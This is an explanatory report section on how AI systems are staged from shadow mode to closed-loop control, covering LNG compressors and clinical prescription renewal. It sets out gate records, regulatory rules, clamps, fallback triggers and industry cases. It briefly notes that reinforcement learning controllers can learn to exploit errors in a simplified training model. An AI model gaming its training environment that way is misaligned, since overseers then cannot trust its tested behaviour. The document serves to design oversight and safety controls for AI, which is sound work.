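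OSHA's rule requires a written procedure for management of change. Before a plant alters its process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it has to consider the technical basis for the change, the effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects need training before start-up.

The procedure doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", which is a part that meets the same design specification as the old one, such as a new valve of the same model. A plant should treat a new version of an AI model as a change, even if the supplier calls it a replacement in kind because it has the same name, inputs and outputs. A valve's specification determines nearly everything that matters about it, but two AI models with the same types of input and output can give different answers.

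A pre-start-up safety review then checks the actual plant. OSHA requires one for new facilities, and for modified ones if the change is significant enough to alter the plant's safety information. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches the design, adequate procedures are in place and staff have completed their training. For an AI controller, they could also check the installed version, the limits on its output and whether operators can switch it off. A review on paper would probably have missed the image-format fault in the Toronto kidney trial.

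These reviews are binding because an inspector can penalise a plant that skips them. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2023) sets out the agency's enforcement policy for the rule.

### Which US rules apply to an LNG plant

Most American LNG plants fall outside OSHA's process safety rule. In an April letter, OSHA (2021) explained that the rule does not apply to LNG facilities, including export terminals, that are subject to PHMSA's regulation, 49 CFR Part 193. Federal law bars OSHA from regulating working conditions that another agency already regulates. The exclusion applies even if the plant holds large amounts of flammable refrigerant. The letter also withdrew two letters, from 1992 and 1998, that had limited the exclusion to fire and explosion hazards.

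Part 193 covers the siting, design, construction, operation and maintenance of LNG facilities that receive gas from a regulated pipeline or deliver gas to one. PHMSA includes liquefaction plants because the gas is still on its way to consumers after it is liquefied. Part 193 also incorporates the 2001 edition of NFPA 59A, the National Fire Protection Association's LNG standard. The standard is voluntary on its own, but PHMSA's *Regulating LNG Facilities* explains that incorporation makes it enforceable.

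OSHA's rule may apply instead to a plant outside the terminal's boundary that treats the gas before liquefaction and stores no LNG. OSHA works with PHMSA to decide such cases one by one. An operator that wants one AI system to adjust both plants could therefore have to satisfy two regulators.

Part 193 requires operators to review their plans and procedures when a component changes significantly, but it has lacked a management-of-change procedure as complete as OSHA's. In 2020 Congress directed PHMSA to write such requirements for large LNG plants, and in May 2025 PHMSA was still collecting comments on how to revise Part 193. An operator that followed only Part 193 might have no formal gate for a new version of an AI controller. Operators can adopt OSHA's procedure voluntarily, and they should do so for a system that adjusts compressors.

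### Hospital committees and the FDA

Many hospitals send proposed AI tools to a governance committee, which typically includes clinicians, data scientists and specialists in law, privacy and information technology. Duke Health in North Carolina reviews tools as they move from development to silent evaluation, then to evaluation of effectiveness, and finally to general use. This process closely resembles the stages described here.

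Such a committee usually gets its power from hospital policy. It can stop a tool only if the hospital's leaders have agreed that nobody may switch one on without its approval. Its members have other jobs and may meet once a month, while a supplier can release an update at any time. A committee that approves "the sepsis model" without naming a version has in effect approved every later version too.

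A manufacturer of software that counts as a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA can authorise the changes listed in it in advance.

The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, describes a plan with three parts. The first lists the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, including the criteria it must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks. A plan might allow a company to retrain a model on images from new scanners and release it without a new submission, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above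 90 per cent and the model meets the plan's other conditions. If sensitivity is 88 per cent, the plan doesn't permit the release.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is part of the terms on which the manufacturer may sell the device. The plan doesn't bind the hospital in the same way, and a fixed test set won't show how the new version performs on the hospital's own data, so the hospital still needs its own gate for each update.

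### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include gas supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices.

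Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of gas, so an AI system in an LNG terminal isn't high-risk just because the terminal handles gas. *Recital 55*, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk category.

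The compressor is harder to classify. The 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, which seems to cover saving energy, but they also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The classification may therefore depend on the plant's other protection. If independent surge protection would stop the compressor safely whatever speed the AI chose, the operator has a good argument that the AI is not a safety component. The argument is much weaker if a bad setting could defeat that protection. The safety engineer has to determine whether it could before the lawyer can sign off.

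Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, according to a law firm's copy of the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so autonomous mode can be lawful. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

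Other articles of the Act require something close to a gate. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own name, must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. They also need procedures for managing modifications and a written framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The Act lets providers decide who signs.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so testing on a working site can bring its own duties. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the rules for real-world tests, which since July 2026 also cover AI in many Annex I products. According to the text on activeMind.legal, a provider must register a test of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure and may run it for no more than six months without an extension.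 A plant with two start-ups a year might have only one in that time. The legal signer should determine before a shadow run begins whether it counts as a real-world test.

A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date is also exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An operator could therefore launch a gas-supply system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no significant design changes. This would give the operator a reason to open a gate early and then put off improvements.

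### A worked gate record

The signers sign a document called the gate record. The example below would let a renewal system move from shadow mode to supervised mode at one clinic.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Renewal agent 2.3, with the hash of its files; the provider's fixed model version; instructions 41; drug-interaction list of 1 October 2026 |
| Scope | Adults renewing listed blood-pressure drugs; a doctor approves every draft |
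| Evidence | First attempt. No serious error in 300 random cases, in at least 60 cases from each named subgroup or in 500 runs of difficult requests. The system answered or escalated 99.3% of eligible requests. Link to the full log |
| Open hazards | The agent can't read scanned letters and could miss a new kidney diagnosis. Until this is fixed, requests from patients with a recent scanned letter go to a doctor without a draft. Owner: patient-safety officer |
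| Signatures | Five names, each with a date, the question answered and any conditions |
| Expiry | 2 May 2027, six months after signing |
| Demotion triggers | A serious error reaches a patient; experts find two or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 300 drafts; the share of escalated requests leaves the range of 8 to 16% for a week; anyone changes a listed component |

The project can pass the gate with the hazard still open, because the clinic has a way to control it and a person responsible for fixing it. If the record had no space for open hazards, the team would have to either delay the whole project or leave this one out.

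The expiry date forces a review even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Patients, prescribing guidelines and staff change gradually, and each change might be too small to set off a trigger. On 2 May the system returns to shadow mode unless the signers renew the approval with recent evidence.

The clinic should also calculate how often a trigger will go off. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, a monthly sample of 300 will contain at least two such drafts about 80 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only 3.7 per cent in any month but about 20 per cent over six months. A clinic that doesn't expect false alarms may be tempted to explain the first one away, and it might do the same with a real one.

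Software can enforce some of these rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that stands between an AI agent and its tools and determines whether each action may proceed. It requires particular types of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one missing change approval. Out-of-date evidence can also fail its checks. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes tampering easier to detect. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite all of it, so the clinic should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

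### Which changes send a system back to shadow mode

| Change | Why the old record may no longer apply | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Any answer may now be different | Replays old requests, then starts a new shadow run |
| The team rewords the instructions | A fix for one drug may alter the answers for another | Replays old requests, then runs in shadow mode for a shorter time if few answers differ |
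| A laboratory changes its codes, or a plant replaces a sensor | The inputs no longer resemble those in the test | Starts a shadow run on live data |
| The agent gains a tool or permission | It can take actions that nobody has tested | Tests the limits on the new tool, then starts a shadow run |
| The clinic adds a drug or patient group | The record contains no such cases | Uses shadow mode for the new cases only |
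| The clinic cuts reviewers or redesigns the approval screen | Doctors may catch fewer errors | Repeats the planted-error test before relying on approvals |

Replaying old requests can save experts a lot of time. Suppose the new version makes the same decision as the old one on 3,000 random archived requests. By the rule of three, it would decide differently on at most about 0.1 per cent of similar requests, so its serious error rate can be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher. Experts don't have to judge any cases to establish this, and if the two versions differ on 40 requests, they need to judge only those 40. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for changes to an agent's rules, with a list of the actions that the change would newly allow, block or send for review.

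Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the team should first run the old version twice to see how often its answers differ. Replay can't reveal a fault in the live data, such as a new laboratory code for potassium.

For each new version of a robot's skill, Qin and colleagues check whether the rest of the system can still use it, whether the existing safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has become less safe, and whether rollback and the other recovery measures still work. Teams can easily forget the last check. If a new version saves its drafts in a format that the old version can't open, rollback will fail when the clinic needs it.

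Some changes can take effect immediately. If a regulator withdraws a drug, the clinic can add a rule that sends every request for it to a doctor. This reduces what the system may do on its own, so waiting for a gate would only prolong the danger. However, the clinic needs enough doctors to handle the extra escalations.

### When signatures become a formality

Five signatures may provide less protection than one, because each signer can assume that somebody else has looked carefully and, after an accident, can point to the other four. As an invented example, suppose a single signer who knows that nobody else will check misses a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. Five signers who each miss it 40 per cent of the time, independently of one another, would all miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if relying on one another raises each signer's miss rate to 80 per cent, all five will miss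 it 33 per cent of the time. Adding signatures therefore helps only if the signers keep checking.

When each signer answers a separate question, it is harder for them to rely on one another. If the safety officer alone vouches for the list of hazards, she knows that no later signer will make up for her carelessness. But a problem may be missed because no question covers it. The technical owner may confirm that an alert works and the clinical lead may confirm that there are enough doctors, while neither notices that the alert goes to an inbox nobody reads. The signers could catch this in a short meeting where they follow one request from start to finish. One executive should also answer for the decision as a whole.

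Commercial pressure is harder to remove. A company may already have promised customers a date, and the safety engineer may report to the manager who promised it. People may then sign with a vague condition such as "monitor closely" instead of refusing. The organisation can reduce this pressure by having the safety engineer and the outside reviewer report to someone other than that manager, and by treating a missing signature as a refusal.

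The strongest remedy is to enforce the gate technically. An administrator outside the project can keep the agent's live account disabled until the record is complete, and the account can shut off automatically on the expiry date. The project's manager can then argue with the signers but can't bypass them. If a senior executive can overrule a refusal, they should have to sign a separate statement with reasons, which stays in the record.

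Publishing the criteria before the stage begins also helps. A company can still set weak criteria, but patients, workers and regulators can then see that they are weak, and the company can't quietly lower them once the results arrive. It should also publish the number of refusals. If signers have approved 20 systems out of 20, all 20 may have been good, or the signers may approve everything. An auditor could test this by putting a wrong version number into a practice record and seeing whether anyone notices.

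A real veto can also lead to too much caution, because a safety officer may be blamed for an accident but not for patients waiting longer while a useful system stays switched off. *VeriWeave Govern* gives a small example of excess caution. The program allowed nothing it should have blocked in 60,000 synthetic cases, but in 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, the rule-based programs were more conservative than the two people who judged the same cases.

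A signer who refuses should have to name the criterion the system has not met and the evidence that would satisfy it. If the reason is a hazard nobody foresaw, the refusal should still stand, and the signer should record the hazard so the team knows what to fix.

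## How are AI systems staged in LNG and similar process plants?

An LNG plant has several layers of automation and protection before anyone adds AI. The people who approve the AI's move to the next stage need to know which layer it can write to, as well as which stage it has reached, because once it takes a bad action, only the other layers can prevent damage.

### The layers of a plant

In basic control, a controller measures one quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve to close the gap, often several times a second. Most controllers use PID control, in which the correction depends on the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The computers that run these controllers make up the plant's distributed control system (DCS).

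Advanced process control (APC) coordinates many basic controllers. It uses a model of how each setting affects each measurement to calculate new setpoints, typically about once a minute. Some plants add an optimiser, which calculates more productive targets every few minutes or hours.

Operators supervise all of this and respond to alarms. If they don't correct a problem in time, the safety instrumented system shuts down the equipment, using its own sensors, logic and valves. Relief valves open mechanically when the pressure gets too high and usually send the gas to a flare. They can keep a vessel from bursting but do little to protect a compressor in surge.

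| Layer | What it does | What an AI may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Holds one flow, pressure or temperature at its setpoint | Read; write settings within limits that it can't change |
| APC and optimisation | Coordinates many setpoints | Read, advise and write targets within the existing limits |
| Alarms and operators | Find and correct what the controls have missed | Group alarms and suggest responses, but never silence an alarm or move its limit |
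| Safety instrumented system | Shuts equipment down at a fixed limit | Read a copy of its status over a one-way link, but never write |
| Relief valves and flare | Release excess pressure | Read any sensors fitted to them |

The ban on writing to the safety instrumented system follows from how engineers estimate risk. Suppose a control fault pushes a compressor towards damage once in ten years, operators miss one such alarm in ten, and the safety system fails once in 100 demands. Multiplying these figures gives damage once in 10,000 years, but only if the three failures are independent. If one AI fault causes the upset and also hides the alarm, the operators can't help, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. If the same fault could also raise the limit at which the safety system acts, the estimate would be once in ten years.

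The AI can raise the risk of damage even when the safety system is fully independent of it. If the AI runs the compressor so close to its limits that upsets happen every year instead of every ten years, damage becomes ten times as likely, even though every safety device works as well as before. The plant should therefore count the alarms and shutdowns that follow the AI's moves and treat an increase as a reason to demote the AI.

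Plants also separate their control networks from their office networks. In *AI in the LNG value chain*, a paper from the consultancy Gas Strategies, Amin and Helliwell-Axe (2026) call this separation a deliberate safety barrier. An AI outside the barrier can read a copy of the plant's data, but writing back to the control network requires a new path through the barrier, which an attacker could also use. Imubit, which sells AI controllers, installs its software inside the isolated network.

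Product names can obscure the boundary between control and safety functions. LNG Industry's *Towards the Autonomous LNG Plant*, an article promoting Honeywell's products, describes a generative AI assistant within a plant's "Integrated Control & Safety System". The two functions may share screens and networks in such a system, so a buyer should ask exactly which parts the assistant can write to.

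### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. It requires the operator to analyse the hazards, decide how much each layer of protection must reduce the risk, and write a specification for every safety function. The operator must then test each function before start-up and at intervals afterwards, and assess any change to it. The safety system must be independent enough of the ordinary controls that a fault in those controls can't disable it.

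The standard also limits how much a plant can rely on ordinary controls. Unless engineers have built a control system to the standard's requirements, they may not assume that it will have a dangerous failure less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or claim that it reduces a risk more than tenfold. The same limits apply to an AI in the control layer, so even an excellent record would not justify weakening the safety system that backs it up.

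Standards for AI in safety work are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The compressor belongs in the second group, which is the easiest to justify because engineers can test the protection without understanding the AI.

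A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will keep the same scope and include general advice on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is final, an operator can't buy an AI controller certified to it and so has to make the safety case for its own plant.

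### From replay to closed loop

Staging usually starts with historical replay, in which engineers feed old plant data to the AI and examine the moves it proposes. Imubit lets customers do this for any past period before they close the loop. Replay makes it easy to find proposals that break a known limit, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the AI's moves.

The next stage is a simulator. It matters most for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and being rewarded for good results. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that this exploration can be unsafe on a real plant. The survey distinguishes statistical safety, where the system stays within a limit on average, from hard safety, where it stays within the limit at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety during both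 training and use, but most standard methods offer statistical safety, and only after training.

A controller could keep a compressor an average of 15 per cent away from surge and still let it surge once a week.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to generate the large amounts of data that reinforcement learning needs. Engineers may therefore train the AI on a simplified model. They should then test it on a more detailed one, because the AI can learn to exploit errors in the model it trained on.

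The AI then runs in shadow mode and, if it passes, moves to open-loop advice. Imubit describes a similar path for LNG refrigerant compressors, in which the AI first gives advice, then makes moves that operators approve, and then runs in closed loop, while operators keep authority over the limits.

The software may barely change between these stages. *New Generation LNG Production Improvement Using AI Technology* describes an "online" method, which automatically feeds predictions to the DCS and APC, and an "offline" method, which gives recommendations. If a supplier's product can do both, the technical owner should confirm that the online connection is physically or electronically disabled, not just switched off in a menu.

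The first closed loop should have narrow limits. The plant can then widen one limit at a time, for example allowing a larger range of speeds in the same weather, and later the same range in hotter weather. If it widens both at once and the compressor runs badly, engineers will find it harder to identify the cause.

### Clamps, fallback and handover

A clamp is a fixed rule outside the AI that limits what reaches the plant. For a setting u with a permitted range from u_min to u_max, the rule is

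u_allowed = min(u_max, max(u_min, u_AI))

A second clamp limits the size of each move. Together, the two clamps prevent the AI from making a large or sudden error. The control system should send the AI the setting it actually applied. Otherwise, if the plant doesn't respond, the AI may keep requesting larger changes, as some controllers do in shadow mode.

Engineers should also count how often the clamps act. If the AI's output stays at the lowest permitted speed all day, the clamp is effectively setting the speed. If the team then widens the range, the plant will run at speeds that the clamp had previously blocked.

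Automatic fallback takes control away from the AI when something goes wrong. A common method is a heartbeat, a number that the AI increases every few seconds. If the number stops changing, the control system treats the AI as failed and ignores its output. A heartbeat shows only that the software is running, so the control system also needs to check the inputs and the plant's condition.

The ordinary controller must then take over without a jolt, which engineers call bumpless transfer. Suppose the AI has moved a valve to 62 per cent open, but the ordinary controller last had it at 48 per cent. If the controller resumed from 48, the valve would suddenly close by 14 percentage points. To prevent this, the controller tracks the valve's position while the AI is in charge. In a simplified controller, the output is K × e + I, where e is the current gap from the setpoint, K is a constant and I is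 the correction built up over time. If K × e is 2 at the moment of transfer, the controller sets I to 60, so its first output is 62.

Handing control to a person takes longer. An operator who hasn't touched the compressor for three weeks needs to know what the AI was doing, why it stopped and how close the compressor is to its limits. If the AI has been running with little margin, the operator takes over with little room for error. A better design holds the setting steady, or moves slowly to a more comfortable one, while the operator reviews the situation.

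### What companies have reported

In the documented cases, AI systems for starting LNG plants give advice, while closed-loop systems adjust a process that is already running.

| System | Stage reached | Reported duration | Main safeguards | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, LNG start-ups | Advisory | Not given | Operators decide; comparison with a proven standard | No figures |
| PETRONAS, LNG start-ups | Advisory | Ten start-ups | Advice takes account of process and equipment limits | Pre-cooldown 44% shorter |
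| Oman LNG, liquefaction | Closed loop | Year-long trial | Stays within the existing APC limits | LNG production up 0.58% |
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene purification | Closed loop | Over four years | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks and a way to stop the AI | Steam use down about 40% |
| Aramco's Fadhili plant, gas treatment | Closed loop | Not given | Safety functions of the existing control system | Amine and steam use down 10–15% |

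All these results come from the operators or their suppliers, and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation of any of them.

#### Advice during LNG start-ups

Woodside Energy, an Australian gas producer, has a tool called Startup Advisor that guides operators through each step of a start-up and compares the plant's performance with a proven standard, according to Woodside's *Artificial Intelligence*. The company says it has proved the tool in live operations, but doesn't say how many start-ups the tool has supported. Andrew Melouney, Woodside's vice president for digital, discussed the company's use of AI in a podcast hosted by MIT Technology Review Insights. The episode isn't independent evidence either, because Infosys sponsored it and promotes it in *Building the Autonomous Enterprise with AI*.

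Woodside also says the tool gives operators confidence in situations they haven't met before. This calls for caution, because comparing a start-up with past ones is least informative when it differs from them. Planting errors in the tool's advice during simulator training would show whether operators' confidence falls when the advice is poor.

In *AI-Driven Live Advisory for LNG Plant Start-Up*, a paper from Malaysia's national oil company, PETRONAS, Lee describes a model trained on 3.4 billion data points from more than 1,800 sensors over 20 years. The model predicts temperatures in the main cryogenic heat exchanger, where the gas becomes liquid, and recommends settings for cooling the exchanger efficiently. The exchanger shrinks as it cools, and uneven cooling can damage it by making some parts shrink more than others.

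The claimed saving comes from comparing ten start-ups with the past average. That average may include start-ups by less experienced crews, or with equipment that PETRONAS has since improved. Lee also reports that six of the ten were the best at their plants in 20 years, which makes a real improvement more plausible. But this result doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra attention a new project attracts. Even if all ten start-ups had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent.

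#### Closed loop at an LNG plant

The optimiser at Oman LNG, supplied by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, shows that closed-loop operation doesn't require a system that learns. Yokogawa's *Real-Time Optimization & Process Digital Twin Solution for LNG Plant* describes a model based on physical principles. The software typically re-estimates the effects of settings on the plant every two hours and calculates new targets every 15 minutes. It sends those targets to the existing advanced process control (APC) system, whose limits it can't exceed. A separate check detects unsteady conditions so that they don't distort the model.

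The reported 0.58 per cent gain in production is small, and it is unclear how it was calculated. The results table also lists 117 days of benefit a year. If the gain applies only to those days, it averages about 0.19 per cent over the whole year. The study also compares 2023 without the optimiser to 2024 with it, so differences in weather or feed gas could explain part of the change.

*Driving decarbonization through intelligent operations* (Al-Uraimi, 2026) lists predictive maintenance and emissions forecasting as the uses of AI at Oman LNG. The plant is therefore better evidence for closed-loop optimisation than for AI control.

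#### Reinforcement learning at a chemical plant

The fullest account of staging comes from ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators at one distillation column were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID control and advanced process control (APC) had not solved the problem. In August 2020, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials began a government-subsidised trial of a reinforcement learning method called FKDPP.

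The team first trained the AI on a simulator. Engineers then checked its actions against plant data and their own knowledge, and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour. The next stage was advisory mode. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, says that operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing in the settings they accepted. The accounts don't describe a separate shadow stage.

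In January 2022 the AI took direct control of the valves and ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or a product that missed its specification. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, it made about 3,360 decisions, but all of them were for one column in the middle of winter. The following year of operation provided stronger evidence because outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption of the system in March 2023.

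In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff describe how operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The colleague may have been right to reassure them. But operators who have to ask permission don't have full authority to intervene, and counting hours without a takeover gives everyone a reason to delay one. The protocol should establish in advance that the operator on duty can stop the AI and explain later.

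Yokogawa's accounts also differ about what happened after the plant's maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. The later account says a new version began running in April 2022, after a shutdown. The accounts may describe different shutdowns. Another plant that wants to rely on this record has reason to ask Yokogawa whether the model changed, since the 35-day run is direct evidence only for the version that completed it.

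The claimed 40 per cent saving compares the AI's steam use with what operators previously used to maintain the liquid level. Two interacting valves are hard to adjust by hand, so the result is a better guide to similar columns than to a compressor that APC already controls well.

#### Agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa's reinforcement learning project closest to LNG is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents there control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. LNG plants need the same step before liquefaction, because any carbon dioxide left in the gas would freeze and block the equipment.

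Yokogawa (2025) says it trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and then connected them to the plant's control system. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process, but doesn't mention in its announcement a period in which operators approved the agents' settings. Yokogawa describes the savings as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

None of these closed-loop systems is a language model. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa architect says generative AI can produce recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". A good record for FKDPP therefore can't justify letting a language-model agent change settings.

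#### The missing shadow phase

No LNG operator appears to have published the dates, exit criteria and results of a shadow phase. Some may have run one privately, since commissioning controllers in open loop is ordinary practice. For an operator planning the length of its first shadow run, the nearest published figure is the six months at ENEOS, which was a period of advice at a chemical plant.

### Staging a refrigerant compressor

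Imubit points out that refrigerant compressors use most of the power in a common type of LNG plant, which makes them an attractive target for AI. Operators can vary a compressor's capacity by changing its speed, throttling the gas or recycling some of it, according to *Optimum Compressor Controls for Closed Loop Refrigeration* (Schmidt, Beard and colleagues, 2019). Recycling protects against surge but wastes power, because the compressor compresses the same gas again.

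An AI rewarded for saving energy will therefore tend to favour less recycling, so it should have no access to the recycle valve that prevents surge. In the invented example below, it can propose only a speed.

The surge margin is the percentage by which gas flow exceeds the flow at which surge begins. The independent surge controller opens the recycle valve if the margin falls to 10 per cent. Power varies roughly with the cube of speed, so running a 40-megawatt compressor 1 per cent slower saves about 1.2 megawatts, provided the plant has spare cooling capacity.

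#### What the shadow log contains

| Item | Entry for 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Air at 31 °C, steady feed gas, sensors healthy |
| Present state | Speed 98% of rated speed, surge margin 18% |
| AI's proposal | Speed 97% |
| Forecast without the change | Surge margin 18% in 15 minutes |
| Forecast with the change | Surge margin 15%, power down 1.2 megawatts, same LNG output |
| Setting after the clamps | 97.8%, because each move can be at most 0.2 percentage points |
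| Operator's action | None |
| Measurement at 14:20 | Surge margin 17.6% |

The log includes two forecasts because the team can check the first whenever the operator leaves the speed alone. If the AI often misjudges the margin when nothing changes, the team can't trust it to predict the effect of a change. The team can test the second forecast only when an operator happens to make a similar change, or when engineers deliberately change the speed slightly and measure the response.

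The shadow run should cover both hot and cold weather. At Oman LNG, compressor power limited the optimiser in summer but not in winter, so a winter shadow run could have missed the most important constraint. If the team can't wait for both, it can restrict the next stage to the temperatures it has tested.

#### Which hazards block promotion

Surge is the first hazard. The AI should stay in shadow mode if even one of its proposals would bring the surge margin below 12 per cent after the clamps have acted. If the clamps keep many other proposals from breaching that limit, the team should also find out why the AI keeps making them.

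Other hazards don't appear in the surge margin. Liquid refrigerant can enter the compressor and damage its blades, some speeds make the shaft vibrate, and a rapid change in cooling can strain the main heat exchanger. The safety engineer needs a tested protection for each before signing.

A frozen sensor is harder to notice. If the flow reading sticks at a healthy value, the AI may keep slowing the machine because the margin looks unchanged. Engineers can freeze that reading in the simulator and see whether the AI, the clamps or an independent sensor stops the slowdown. If none does, the AI does not advance to the next stage.

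#### Who approves each move

The panel operator decides on each move in both advisory and supervised mode. In supervised mode, a pending move expires after five minutes so that she can't approve it after conditions have changed. She can approve only moves within the agreed range. A wider range needs the process engineer, the compressor specialist and the plant's management-of-change procedure.

Nobody approves individual moves in closed loop. The operator switches the AI on after checking the plant's condition and can switch it off without giving a reason. At first, the AI may choose speeds from 97.5 to 98.5 per cent and make one move every five minutes. From 98 per cent, even a faulty AI would need three moves to reach the lower limit, which would take at least ten minutes.

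That speed range isn't enough protection by itself. If each percentage-point reduction in speed lowers the surge margin by three points, the lowest allowed speed leaves a margin of 16.5 per cent in the conditions recorded above. But a change in the feed gas could reduce the margin to 13 per cent before the AI does anything, and the same half-point reduction in speed would then lower it to 11.5 per cent. The clamp therefore has to calculate the current margin as well as check the speed.

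#### What forces fallback

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before the AI may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat stops for 30 seconds | Hold the speed, then transfer to ordinary control | Technical owner finds the fault |
| Flow sensor disagrees with its backup | Ignore the AI and alert the operator | Technician repairs or checks the sensor |
| Surge margin falls below 12% | Return gradually to the speed before the AI's last move | Engineers review the event |
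| More than ten alarms in ten minutes | Withhold proposals and use ordinary control | Operator confirms that the plant is steady |
| Air temperature leaves the tested range | Return slowly to the normal speed | Temperature returns to the range, or the AI passes a new gate |

The surge controller acts at 10 per cent even if all of these responses fail. Engineers should trigger each fallback before closing the loop, including at least one during a night shift, when fewer people are available.

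### Faster autonomy or permanent advice?

The industry's case for moving faster starts with how much manual work varies. LNG Industry's article argues that plants depend too heavily on individual operators' experience, and that many of those operators are retiring. More frequent spot sales also force plants to change their output more often. The article claims production and cost gains of 4 to 6 per cent from early automation, but attributes them particularly to advanced process control (APC). These gains support installing conventional control where a plant lacks it, but don't show what AI would add.

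A project at a large LNG facility in Southeast Asia provides better evidence that compressor settings are worth improving. Digital Refining reports that shifting load between compressors in hot weather was worth $30 million a year. Engineers found that opportunity with simulation software, so a plant can get some of the benefit without giving an AI any control.

Those who prefer to keep AI systems advisory argue that operators have information the AI lacks. Every ten minutes, an older tool at Woodside's Pluto LNG plant gave operators four options for raising production. Operators made the decision because maintenance work could make the higher output dangerous or impossible, the company's technology chief explained in iTnews' *Woodside uses big data to boost plant production*.

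Another reason is the risk of irreversible harm. JPT's *AI Spectrum* reports that Gin Kinney of the power company NRG Energy told an energy conference in March 2026 that people must retain authority over decisions that could cause such harm. Qatar News Agency's *LNG 2026 Conference* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Joshua Divin of ABS described the energy sector as risk-averse about safety and in no rush.

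Small gains also leave little room for mistakes. An increase of 0.58 per cent equals about two days' production over a full year, or about 16 hours' production if the optimiser runs for only 117 days. One unnecessary shutdown could cancel the 16-hour gain.

But keeping an AI permanently in an advisory role can be less safe than it sounds. The ENEOS operators had to make about 96 rounds of adjustments a day. If an AI proposed every one and was nearly always right, they would probably soon copy its numbers without much thought. For small, frequent and reversible moves, a tested clamp may protect the plant better than a tired operator's approval, and closed loop has worked for years in at least one such case, at ENEOS.

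Start-ups are different, because conditions change quickly and nobody has published a comparable record of AI control. Plants could use AI during a start-up without asking operators to judge every move. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes using reinforcement learning to improve operating recipes. The steps in these recipes are often simple ramps or constant settings that last until the plant meets a condition. Engineers could test such a recipe on the simulator and approve it days before the start-up. The operator would then follow a procedure she had already studied, and could stop at any step if the plant didn't respond as expected.

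## How are AI systems staged in prescription renewals and referrals?

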